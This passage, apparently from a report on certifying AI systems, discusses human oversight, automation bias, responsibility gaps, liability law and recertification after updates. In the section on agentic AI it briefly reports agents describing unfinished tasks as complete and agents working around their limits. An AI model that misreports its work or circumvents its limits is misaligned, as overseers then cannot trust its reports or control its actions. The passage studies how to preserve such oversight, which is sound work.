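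Control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander might carry out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon would be under meaningful human control, and the commander would clearly be to blame.

### Four properties to check

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) derive from these conditions four properties that are more practical. They mainly suggest ways to design for these properties, but an assessor could also look for evidence of each.

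The people responsible should explicitly define where the system can work and where it ought to be used, and the system should stay within those limits. An assessor could read the definition, ask whether applicants had a say in it, and test whether the sorting tool refuses to rank a surgeon's application. Moral limits are harder to enforce than technical ones, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect them to remain blurred.

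People and the AI system need compatible representations of the task and of each other's abilities. A car is dangerous if the driver believes the car is in control while its software operates as if the driver is. In hiring, the employer may define "competent" differently from the way the software measures it. An assessor could test for such mismatches by asking recruiters to predict the tool's verdicts on 50 applications and estimate how often it is wrong, then comparing their answers with the test results.

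**Ability and authority.** A person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A driver has the authority to take the wheel but lacks the ability if the car warns her only at the last second. An assessor could measure how long an intervention takes and check that it works. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that overriding the system should not hurt a person's career. For a hiring system, the assessor should therefore also ask whether the employer judges recruiters by how many applications they process.

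Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and others should be able to trace any outcome back to such decisions. An assessor could pick twenty rejected applications and try to find out who chose the threshold, who approved the tool and who confirmed each rejection. The assessor could then interview these people to find out whether they knew at the time that they were responsible.

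Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient. Each is a matter of degree, and they don't say how much of each is enough. A certification scheme would therefore have to set its own pass marks, which involves the same value judgments as setting them for accuracy and fairness.

### What Article 14 requires

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the part of the AI Act on human oversight, providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can do five things:

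- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

An extra rule for remote biometric identification requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities. If each person independently missed 20% of false matches, only 4% would get past both. But if both tend to trust the machine, they will often miss the same ones.

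These rules most closely match the property of ability and authority. Unlike the tracing condition, they do not require at least one person to both understand the system and accept responsibility for its effects.

Human oversight requirements are also hard to check with traditional compliance tests, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out. A provider can show that the sorting tool has a working stop button, but whether a recruiter dares to press it depends on her employer. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people, but the conformity assessment happens before the sale and examines the provider, so no assessor has to watch a recruiter at work.

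### Do overseers catch mistakes?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green compares these policies with research on how people use automated advice and concludes that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect.

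Some overseers trust the machine too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Others make worse decisions when they override the machine. In several US jurisdictions, judges often detained defendants whom a risk assessment tool had recommended for release, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

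Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it, and explanations of a system's output can make people trust that output more even when it is wrong. A more promising approach is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's suggestion. Green himself reports a counterexample to his conclusion, in which child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of their screening tool's errors.

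Much of this research concerns risk scores and older automation, so it may not predict how well people oversee newer systems. But errors become harder to detect as systems improve. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) included a 20-minute task in which participants checked automatically graded exams. Participants were told in the instructions that errors are hard to detect because people only use AI systems that are very good at their task.

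A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let *e* be the share of the sorting tool's verdicts that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a recruiter corrects, and *w* the share of correct verdicts that she wrongly reverses. Then:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Suppose the tool makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 applications. The recruiter corrects 30 of them but also reverses 4% of the 950 correct verdicts, which adds 38 new mistakes. The total rises from 50 to 58, although she corrected most of the tool's mistakes. If a better version of the tool made only 10 mistakes and she corrected and reversed verdicts at the same rates, the total would rise from 10 to about 44.

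An assessor learns little from how often overseers agree with a system. Some European regulators treat very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, but it could also mean that the system is usually right. The high agreement between physicians and AI in Utah is ambiguous for the same reason.

A better test is to plant known errors among real cases and measure both *c* and *w*. Even if a recruiter catches all 30 planted errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share she misses is about 10%. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, because someone who expects a mistake in every third application will be unusually alert.

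Even a careful recruiter may miss a pattern that appears only across many applicants. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of interview software that transcribes some applicants' speech less accurately than others'. The recruiter can ignore the software's evaluation and judge an applicant herself. A second layer of staff monitors the system as a whole and can switch the evaluation off, and a third checks compliance and proposes ways to fix unfairness. An assessor could test each layer by planting an error for it to find.

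### The moral crumple zone

Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. As Green recounts, the three companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the companies also had more influence over its use than the detective did.

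In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system she could hardly control, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The Detroit case fits this pattern only partly, because the investigators could have done more to check the match, but their mistakes do not excuse the people who gave them such an unreliable tool.

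A certificate that only records that an overseer was present could create a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system she had little control over. Suppose an employer asks one recruiter to confirm 600 rejections in an eight-hour day, which leaves her 48 seconds for each. Reading them properly would take five minutes each, or 50 hours in total. The certificate states that a trained person reviews every rejection, and her name appears next to each one in the log. If the best applicant is rejected and complains, the employer and the provider can both blame the recruiter.

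Better records alone would make her position worse, because they would tie her more firmly to decisions she had no time to make. An assessor who checks that outcomes are traceable to a person must also check that this person had the time, information and authority to change them. Green would go further and require public bodies to publish evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain approval through a democratic review, before they adopt an algorithm for important decisions.

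### Agents that take thousands of steps

If an AI agent takes 5,000 steps and a person spends 20 seconds approving each, the approvals take almost 28 hours, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. Reviewing only summaries saves time, but the agent may cause damage before anyone notices a pattern.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that people exercise more of their control in advance. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, what to consider when the rules do not settle a case, and when to hand control back to a person. She later inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

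In their example, the head of a research group lets an agent manage her correspondence. It declines some meetings each day, always for a plausible reason. Over a week, it declines mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. No single refusal is clearly wrong, but she considers supervising students an important part of her job. She can add this to the agenda so that the agent treats the next week's requests differently.

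The proposal requires technology that lets the agenda express reasons and exceptions, lets people compare the agent's actions with the agenda, and makes revisions reliably take effect. An assessor could test whether revisions take effect by changing the agenda to give students priority and running the same week of requests again. If the agent still turned the students away, it would not be tracking the reasons in the agenda.

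Inspection works only if the records are accurate. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 study of deployed agents in which testers found eleven kinds of failure, including reporting unfinished tasks as complete. Logs should therefore come from software that the agent cannot alter. The limits on an agent need similar protection, since agents can work around them, as Anthropic's models did.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that their method can produce tidy agendas and inspection records without any real influence on the agent. They also doubt that current agents fully meet their three demands, and conclude that high-risk uses should wait until agents do. Whether earlier deployment would also violate Article 14 depends on the case, because the Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

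Their account of responsibility covers a single person in charge of one or more agents, but not agents that negotiate with one another or agents under an organisation's control. This is a serious limitation for certification, since most certified agents would probably work for companies in which one employee writes the agenda, another reads the logs and a third decides whether to keep using the agent.

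### Certification instead of control

Cummings (2019), a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, calls meaningful human control "illusory" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and wants to replace it with "meaningful human certification". She describes how American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994 after mistaking them for Iraqi ones, killing all 26 people on board. People were in control throughout, and one investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

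Cummings argues that people under time pressure overlook important information, and that they need about half a second to react even when paying full attention. She would have people make the important decisions earlier. Senior officials would certify that a target is legitimate and under what conditions, and rigorous tests would have to show that the weapon identifies and engages targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She thinks that if the weapon passed, commanders could be morally obliged to prefer it to a human pilot.

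She thought some missiles already met this standard for fixed, well-mapped targets. But she wanted people to keep identifying moving targets, because engineers in 2019 did not know how to test learned vision systems for possible errors. Her alternative therefore depends on evidence from such tests, which is the hardest kind to get.

Cummings disagrees with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven less than it seems. All three agree that control need not be close to the outcome in time or space, and Cummings writes that the most meaningful control lies in choosing the targets and conditions beforehand. IDx-DR, which works without a doctor and had to meet pass marks set in advance, is a civilian example of her approach.

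An assessor could compare the sorting tool's error rate when used alone with the recruiter's alone and that of the two together. If the two together do no better than the tool alone, the certificate should not count the recruiter's review as protection against errors. There may still be reasons to keep her involved, since she can explain a decision to an applicant and may be the first to notice when the tool starts to reject everyone who used to work at a factory that has just closed.

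## Who answers when a certified system does harm?

A person who could have kept a harmful system off the market had some control over it, even if they never watched it operate. Logicians have turned this idea into a definition of responsibility precise enough to apply to approval procedures, including certification.

### Could anyone have said no?

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) call someone responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the decision, that person could have prevented it no matter what the others did. A procedure has a responsibility gap if it can lead to an outcome for which nobody is responsible in this sense.

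Suppose a developer, a certification body and a deployer vote at the same time on whether to release an AI system, and all three vote yes. The system then does harm.

| Approvals needed for release | Who could have stopped it alone |
|---|---|
| Any two of the three | Nobody |
| All three | Each of them |
| The certification body and one other | Only the certification body |

Under the two-of-three rule, a single refusal would still leave two votes in favour, so each voter can truthfully say their own vote made no difference. Naumov and Tao illustrate the all-three rule with a missile launch. The US president has to order it and two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, so each of the three could have prevented it.

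Voting in turn does not close the gap in the two-of-three rule. If the developer and then the certification body approve, the deployer's vote no longer matters. Neither of the first two could have been sure of stopping the release, since the other two parties might have approved it. But if either had refused, the release would have depended on the deployer, who would then have been responsible for it. The developer and the certification body are therefore both responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls second-order responsibility.

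A certification body with a veto is therefore responsible, in the logicians' sense, for every harmful release it approves. Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, recommend designing procedures so that at least a chosen number of parties, *k*, are responsible for every harmful outcome, which protects against a single party that makes a mistake or acts in bad faith. They prove that the decisions in any such procedure can be redistributed so that it needs only *k* parties in total. So by this measure, a long list of approvers is no safer than a short list of parties who each have a veto.

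Giving several parties a veto can still make them careless. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, warn that when several parties could each have prevented a harm, each may leave prevention to the others and blame them afterwards. For example, a certification body might assume that the employer will test the sorting tool on its own applicants, while the employer assumes that the certificate makes this unnecessary.

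Vetoes also create a responsibility gap when a beneficial system is rejected. If all three approvals are necessary and the certification body wrongly rejects a system that would have saved patients' sight, no party, including the certification body, could have guaranteed the release by voting yes. Naumov and Tao prove that, if everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure avoids both kinds of gap only if some party always reaches a point where it can decide the outcome either way by itself.

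The definition does not require foresight. Naumov and Tao consider a man who draws one of two straws without knowing which is short. He could have prevented the outcome by drawing the other straw, but he did not know which one to draw, so they also study a stricter definition that requires knowing how to prevent the outcome. Even this definition does not excuse the certification body, because it always knows that a refusal would block the release, though it may not know that the system will do harm. An assessor who carefully tested a system and missed an undetectable fault is therefore as responsible as one who took a bribe.

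The definition can also be too lenient. If all three parties know that a system is dangerous and approve it anyway under the two-of-three rule, none of them counts as responsible. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose 1969 essay is the usual source for the underlying principle, constructed cases in which the principle fails. The definition is useful for finding procedures in which no single party can block approval, but it does not determine whether a party that could have blocked it deserves blame, or who should pay the victim.

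### The breast implant case

Liability is the legal duty to compensate victims for harm. Courts have already had to decide whether a certification body is liable for a product it didn't make.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, describes what happened. TÜV Rheinland first approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and certified the design of its silicone implants in March 2004. But from October 2002, PIP had been filling implants with a gel other than the one in its certification file. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and health authorities recommended that women have the implants removed as a precaution. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and a court later convicted its managers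 of fraud. Since PIP could not pay, many victims sued TÜV Rheinland.

Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany, demanded €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud to anyone who checked them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what a notified body has to do. The EU court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but must take all necessary steps if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The judgment also said that the notified body's involvement serves to protect patients, but it left the conditions for liability to national law. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year.

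French courts have been more favourable to victims, though not consistently. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), a court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court overturned this, and the Cour de cassation overturned the appeal ruling in 2018. The Paris court then found TÜV Rheinland liable, but only for the period from September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

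In a parallel case with more than 8,500 parties, a court in Aix-en-Provence concluded in 2021 that a mismatch between PIP's purchases and its production called for an unannounced visit. In 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. PIP had removed its purchases of the unapproved gel from its records but had not falsified the figures for the approved one, and the auditors had checked the purchasing department. An unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew that auditors were coming.

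Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported in February that the Aix court had awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each. In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties, but overturned the compensation part of the 2021 ruling and sent that question to a court in Lyon. The Aix court had held the company liable for implants from April 2001 onwards, even though the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the mismatch in November 2004.

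Under the logicians' definition, TÜV Rheinland was responsible for the whole period because it could have withheld its approval at any time. The Cour de cassation, however, held that liability could not begin until there was something a careful auditor could have noticed.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) points out that criminal courts found the company to be a victim of PIP's fraud, and argues that its task was to verify procedures, not to test products. But a company can be a victim of fraud and still have been careless. PIP's managers deserve far more blame than the auditors, but because PIP was insolvent, TÜV Rheinland may have to pay more.

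The French rulings do not bind courts that apply the EU AI Act, but similar anomalies could appear in an AI audit. A provider might claim that recruiters checked 50,000 training examples, while its accounts show no payments to recruiters. A notified body that had seen those accounts would struggle to argue that its job was only to review procedures.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturers took every reasonable precaution, so victims do not need to find anyone at fault. The directive explicitly includes software. Its recitals, printed in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), add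 that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, even if customers use the system only through the cloud.

EU countries must write these rules into national law by the same date. Less than four months before the deadline, a survey by the law firm Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished.

The victim still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, which is hard for someone who cannot examine the software. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. The court presumes a defect in any of these cases:

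- The manufacturer does not disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If technical complexity still makes the case too difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

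Breaking a safety rule thus hurts a manufacturer more than following the rules helps it. Courts take safety requirements into account, but a manufacturer that has met them all must still pay if its product is defective, unless the law required the defect. A certificate is not a defence, although a manufacturer can present it as evidence that the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. The postponement of the AI Act weakens the presumption for now, because a provider cannot break the Act's rules for high-risk systems before they apply.

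One defence resembles Matthias's argument about unforeseeable machines. A manufacturer does not have to pay if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. But this test applies for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, for example by supplying updates, so the defence may fail if a fault that nobody could have found on the day of sale becomes discoverable a year later. According to Reed Smith, countries can exclude this defence, and Finland will continue to do so.

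Courts will have to decide what counts as a defect in a system that everyone expects to make mistakes. If an AI system detects 87% of patients with a serious eye disease and one of the patients it misses goes blind, she could argue that a device that misses visible damage is defective. The manufacturer could reply that nobody is entitled to expect 100% detection, and that its system exceeded the pass mark a regulator had accepted. The directive does not settle this, so the thresholds that assessors choose for certification may influence how courts define a defect.

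The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Discrimination and purely financial losses do not by themselves give anyone a claim. The excellent applicant whom the sorting tool rejects would therefore have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

Certification bodies are not on the list of companies that can be liable, but victims can still sue them for negligence under national law, as they did in the PIP case. A manufacturer has to pay the victim the full amount it owes even if an assessor or deployer also made a mistake. It can then try to recover some of the money from them, if national law allows.

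In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a provider's or deployer's breach of certain duties caused the AI system's harmful output. This might have helped the rejected applicant. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

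### Naming a responsible party in advance

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to avoid disputes about who was driving. A car can be authorised as self-driving only if a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, takes responsibility for how the car drives. While the car drives itself, the person in the driver's seat generally cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding. This immunity helps to prevent a moral crumple zone, in which a person is blamed for the failure of a system she had little control over. She must still take over when the car signals her to, after a reasonable warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the whole act in the second half of 2027.

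When an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, a 2018 act requires the insurer to pay the victims. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever is liable, such as the manufacturer. A pedestrian with a broken leg therefore doesn't have to wait for experts to find out whether a sensor, a map or a software update caused the crash.

Although no law required it, the maker of IDx-DR similarly accepted liability for the system's diagnoses in its contracts. The American Medical Association has recommended since 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI accept such liability and carry insurance for it. This is sensible because a family doctor who cannot read retinal images has no way to check the result, while the developer can improve the system.

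But a contract binds only those who sign it. A patient can still sue the clinic, and the developer's promise then determines who ultimately pays. That promise is worth little if the developer goes bankrupt, as PIP did, unless an insurer covers it.

These arrangements can close a gap in liability without closing the gap in blame. If a self-driving car causes a crash that nobody could have foreseen, its company may have to pay even though none of its engineers did anything wrong. Conversely, an executive may deserve blame for hiding a risk that happened not to injure anyone.

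### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

Some legislators want certification to reduce a developer's liability. In 2025, California's Senate Bill 813 proposed that the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Under an early version, a developer whose system was certified at the time of an injury could have used the certificate as a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The bill did not pass that year. Bills in 2026 also proposed state-approved private assessors, often called "independent verification organizations".

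Supporters argue that a liability shield would give companies a reason to seek certification voluntarily, which few of the early schemes managed to do. It would also make costs more predictable, because without it a developer might have to defend the same design before many juries that apply different standards. They also argue that an assessor with access to the system may judge its safety better than a jury can. Without a shield, certification could even hurt a developer, because a victim's lawyers could use the assessor's list of remaining risks to show that the company knew about them.

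US law already has a shield of this kind for some medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a catheter that burst during a heart procedure, the Supreme Court held that the FDA's full approval of a high-risk device blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. Most medical AI lacks this protection because it is cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing device, and that kind of clearance generally does not block such claims.

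The main objection to a liability shield is that it leaves victims to bear the cost when a certified system injures them. It also weakens the developer's incentive to keep improving a system after it passes. Suppose a certified system will cause $1 million in injuries next year, and a $300,000 update would prevent half of that harm. The update would save the developer $500,000 if it had to pay for the injuries, but nothing if it were fully shielded.

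The protection from liability that a certificate gives should also depend on how much the certificate proves, which for AI is often not much. A system that passes a hundred trials without a failure could still fail nearly 3% of the time. A complete defence would give a developer the same protection whether the assessor ran a hundred trials or a hundred thousand. It would also encourage developers to choose the approved assessor that is easiest to satisfy.

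A weaker liability shield is easier to justify. The law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, but let victims show otherwise. The presumption could cover only risks that the assessor tested for, and end once the developer learned of a new danger or hid evidence. A legislature could also require insurance that pays victims even when the developer's defence succeeds. Developers would have less certainty but still have a reason to seek certification, and victims would not have to pay for harm from risks the tests missed.

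### Can the AI system itself be liable?

All these rules need a company or person to sue. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) describe an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody left to hold liable.

The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, propose giving some agents a limited form of legal personhood. They compare this to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and have it sold to pay a claim if its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Under their proposal, a court could likewise seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. They treat personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could be subject to sanctions without being able to vote. It would not need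 to be conscious, just as a ship or a company does not.

An agent may be harder to hold to account than a ship. A ship is valuable, can only be in one port at a time, and usually has an owner who wants it back. An agent may have little money, and someone could copy its software to another country before a court acts. Leibo and colleagues recognise that an agent must be identifiable before anyone can sanction it, and suggest registration or a cryptographic identity. But a victim who won a judgment against a registered agent would still get no compensation if the agent had no money.

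Personhood could also help companies avoid liability if the law treated the agent as a substitute for its owner. A company could let an agent with $1,000 in its account do risky work, then tell injured people to seek compensation from the agent. Concerns like this led more than 150 experts to sign an open letter in 2018 against a European Parliament proposal to consider "electronic persons". In 2024, Utah prohibited legal personhood for AI.

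Legal personhood would not make an agent morally responsible either. A court can seize an agent's account without assuming that the software understands what it did, and people who released the agent carelessly would still be to blame. For agents with an owner, a rule that names the owner as liable and requires insurance would help victims more than personhood would. Personhood is easier to defend as a last resort for agents that have money but no owner. Lawmakers could make such cases rarer by requiring server companies to shut down any agent that has no living person or existing company registered as liable for it.

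## How long does a certificate hold?

A certificate describes a system as it was when the assessor tested it, under the conditions of the test. If version 2.1 of the sorting tool passes in March, an employer who relies on the certificate in October assumes that nothing important has changed since. That assumption can fail in four ways.

The provider may update the tool, for example by retraining it on the latest applications. Or the tool may keep learning in use, so that it changes a little whenever a recruiter corrects it. Two employers who bought the same version could then end up with different tools.

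Another company may also replace the general-purpose model inside the system. Suppose a newer sorting tool sends each CV to a language model that the provider rents from an AI developer. If the developer retires that model, the provider has to switch to a successor, which may produce different results for the same CVs.

Finally, the world can change while the system stays the same. A hospital's triage system, which decides which emergency patients to treat first, may become unreliable when an outbreak brings in many more older patients than its developers expected.

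A system's surroundings also include other AI systems. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, describes a hospital where one system rates each patient's surgical risk. A second system uses that rating to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward after surgery. The first system's provider recalibrates it, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system's alarms may get worse as a result, because its provider tested it with the old ratings.

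### When does a change require a new assessment?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Whoever makes such a change legally becomes the provider of a new system, even if they only bought the original.

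Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment after a change that the provider planned in advance and the first assessment covered. For example, the sorting tool's provider could plan to retrain it every month on the same kind of data and keep the gap between women and men below five points. If retraining pushed the gap to seven points, the change would fall outside the plan.

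CERRE tests the rule on a retailer whose software ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification, but smaller ones are harder to classify.

| Change | Why the answer is unclear |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses the software for all its job openings | It affects more people but works as before |
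| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | The code and training data stay the same, but the risks may not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy changes significantly, but the vendor may have planned for this |

In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases. CERRE suggests including lists of examples, as existing EU guidance on medical devices does. It also notes that, under the Commission's non-binding guide to EU product rules, a new assessment need not repeat tests of anything the change did not affect.

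Providers can reduce the number of new assessments by describing planned changes broadly in the first one. This is reasonable if they also test the whole range of changes. But most providers assess their own systems, so the same company decides what it foresaw and whether a later change went beyond it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's documentation duties into questions for providers, such as how they define a relevant change and how they tell it from a minor one. If providers answer these before they change anything, authorities can check their later decisions against the answers.

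When the world changes but the system doesn't, the Act relies on post-market monitoring, because the test for substantial modification only covers changes to the system. Throughout a system's lifetime, its provider must collect and analyse data on its performance, some of it from deployers, and check whether the system still complies. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the rules for listed uses apply.

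### When is a changed system still the same system?

In May 2026, Andrea Ferrario argued in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* that these rules depend on an old philosophical question about when a changing thing remains the same thing. In his example, the provider of a triage system retrains it overnight for about a month in response to an outbreak. The provider also adds fairness constraints and a feature that explains decisions, and the hospital's engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree and want a full reassessment.

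Ferrario's answer is that an AI system remains the same as long as three things do:

- its function, which is what its designers built it to do
- its trustworthiness profile, the list of requirements that define working properly
- its trustworthiness level, a score for how well it meets them overall.

The new fairness constraints and explanations change the triage system's profile, so it counts as a new system unless the provider planned for them. This is true even if its accuracy stays the same, because accuracy is only one item in the profile.

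To avoid a reassessment after every small fluctuation, Ferrario would divide the score into a few broad levels, such as high, medium and low. A slight drop in accuracy would then matter only if it moved the system to a lower level.

This makes the decision easier to check, but a single score can hide a serious problem. If the sorting tool became more accurate for most applicants and much less accurate for those over fifty, its overall level might not change. Providers also choose how much weight each requirement gets, although Ferrario wants them to declare and justify their choices. Taken literally, his criterion also counts a system as new when it improves enough to reach a higher level. A certification scheme would do better to set a minimum for each important requirement and treat only declines as a reason to reassess.

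Ferrario also asks when two copies count as the same system. The triage provider has sold licences to twelve institutions. If one hospital's engineers have altered their copy, test results from the other eleven may not apply to it. He finds that the AI Act has no explicit rule for this.

### Systems already on the market

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt, even if the provider has sold only one unit. The exemption ends if the system's design changes significantly, and the provider must then meet all the requirements, including the conformity assessment.

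The exemption spares companies from reassessing products they designed before the rules applied, but it also gives them a reason not to improve those products. Suppose a provider discovers that its exempt tool underrates applicants over fifty, and that only a redesign would fix this. The redesign would require a full assessment, which the provider could avoid by leaving the fault in place, although it might still face a discrimination claim.

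It may also be hard to tell when the exemption has ended. An exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be no record of its original performance or of the changes its provider had planned. And if the applicants change but the design doesn't, the exemption continues no matter how badly the tool performs.

### Approving changes in advance

US regulators already approve some changes to medical AI in advance. When a manufacturer applies to sell a device, it can include a predetermined change control plan. According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance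 on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024).

For example, the maker of a retina scanner might plan to support a second camera. The plan could require a test on new patients, with a sensitivity of at least 85% and a specificity of at least 82.5%, and separate results for older people. If the updated software passed, the maker could release it without asking the FDA again. The maker would need a new application to have the scanner detect a different disease, which the plan doesn't mention.

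This is stricter than a general statement that the software will improve over time, because the regulator sees the tests and pass marks before the maker knows the results. But the plan also needs a fixed minimum sensitivity. If it compares each update only with the previous version and allows a drop of one percentage point each time, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 87% to 77%.

An approved change can still mislead users. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) consider cases where an updated system gives a new answer to the same input and users cannot tell why. A doctor may have learned over months which of a system's warnings to take seriously, and an update can make that experience unreliable. Without updates, the system would gradually become less suited to its patients, but announcing every update would overwhelm doctors with notices. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore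 propose thresholds for how large a change must be before the provider tells a given group of users.

A plan for one product may also overlook the products that depend on it. In CERRE's hospital example, the update to the surgical risk rating followed such a plan but could still have made the ward alarms less reliable.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of changing a system without updating its safety documents. Its flight-control software included a function called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and let it move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor at a time.

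The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers said they did not. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020.

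MCAS was ordinary software that did not learn, and it was changed before the certificate was issued, so the change could have been caught during certification. But the people responsible for judging the risk did not know what the software could do. An AI provider could create the same problem by raising an agent's spending limit from $100 to $10,000 after the assessment. That might change only one number in a settings file, but it would make the agent's mistakes up to a hundred times as expensive.

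The 737 MAX was also a new version of an older aircraft, so the FAA concentrated on what had changed. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities recommended that regulators examine how each change affects the whole aircraft. The same advice applies when an AI provider follows the Commission's product guide and skips tests of unaffected parts. Someone first has to show that the change did not affect those parts.

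### Why AI agents are harder

An AI agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, tools and memory as well as its model, so it can change even when nobody updates the agent. For example, a recruitment agent might record in its memory that a manager turned down three applicants from the same college, then start to rank other applicants from that college lower.

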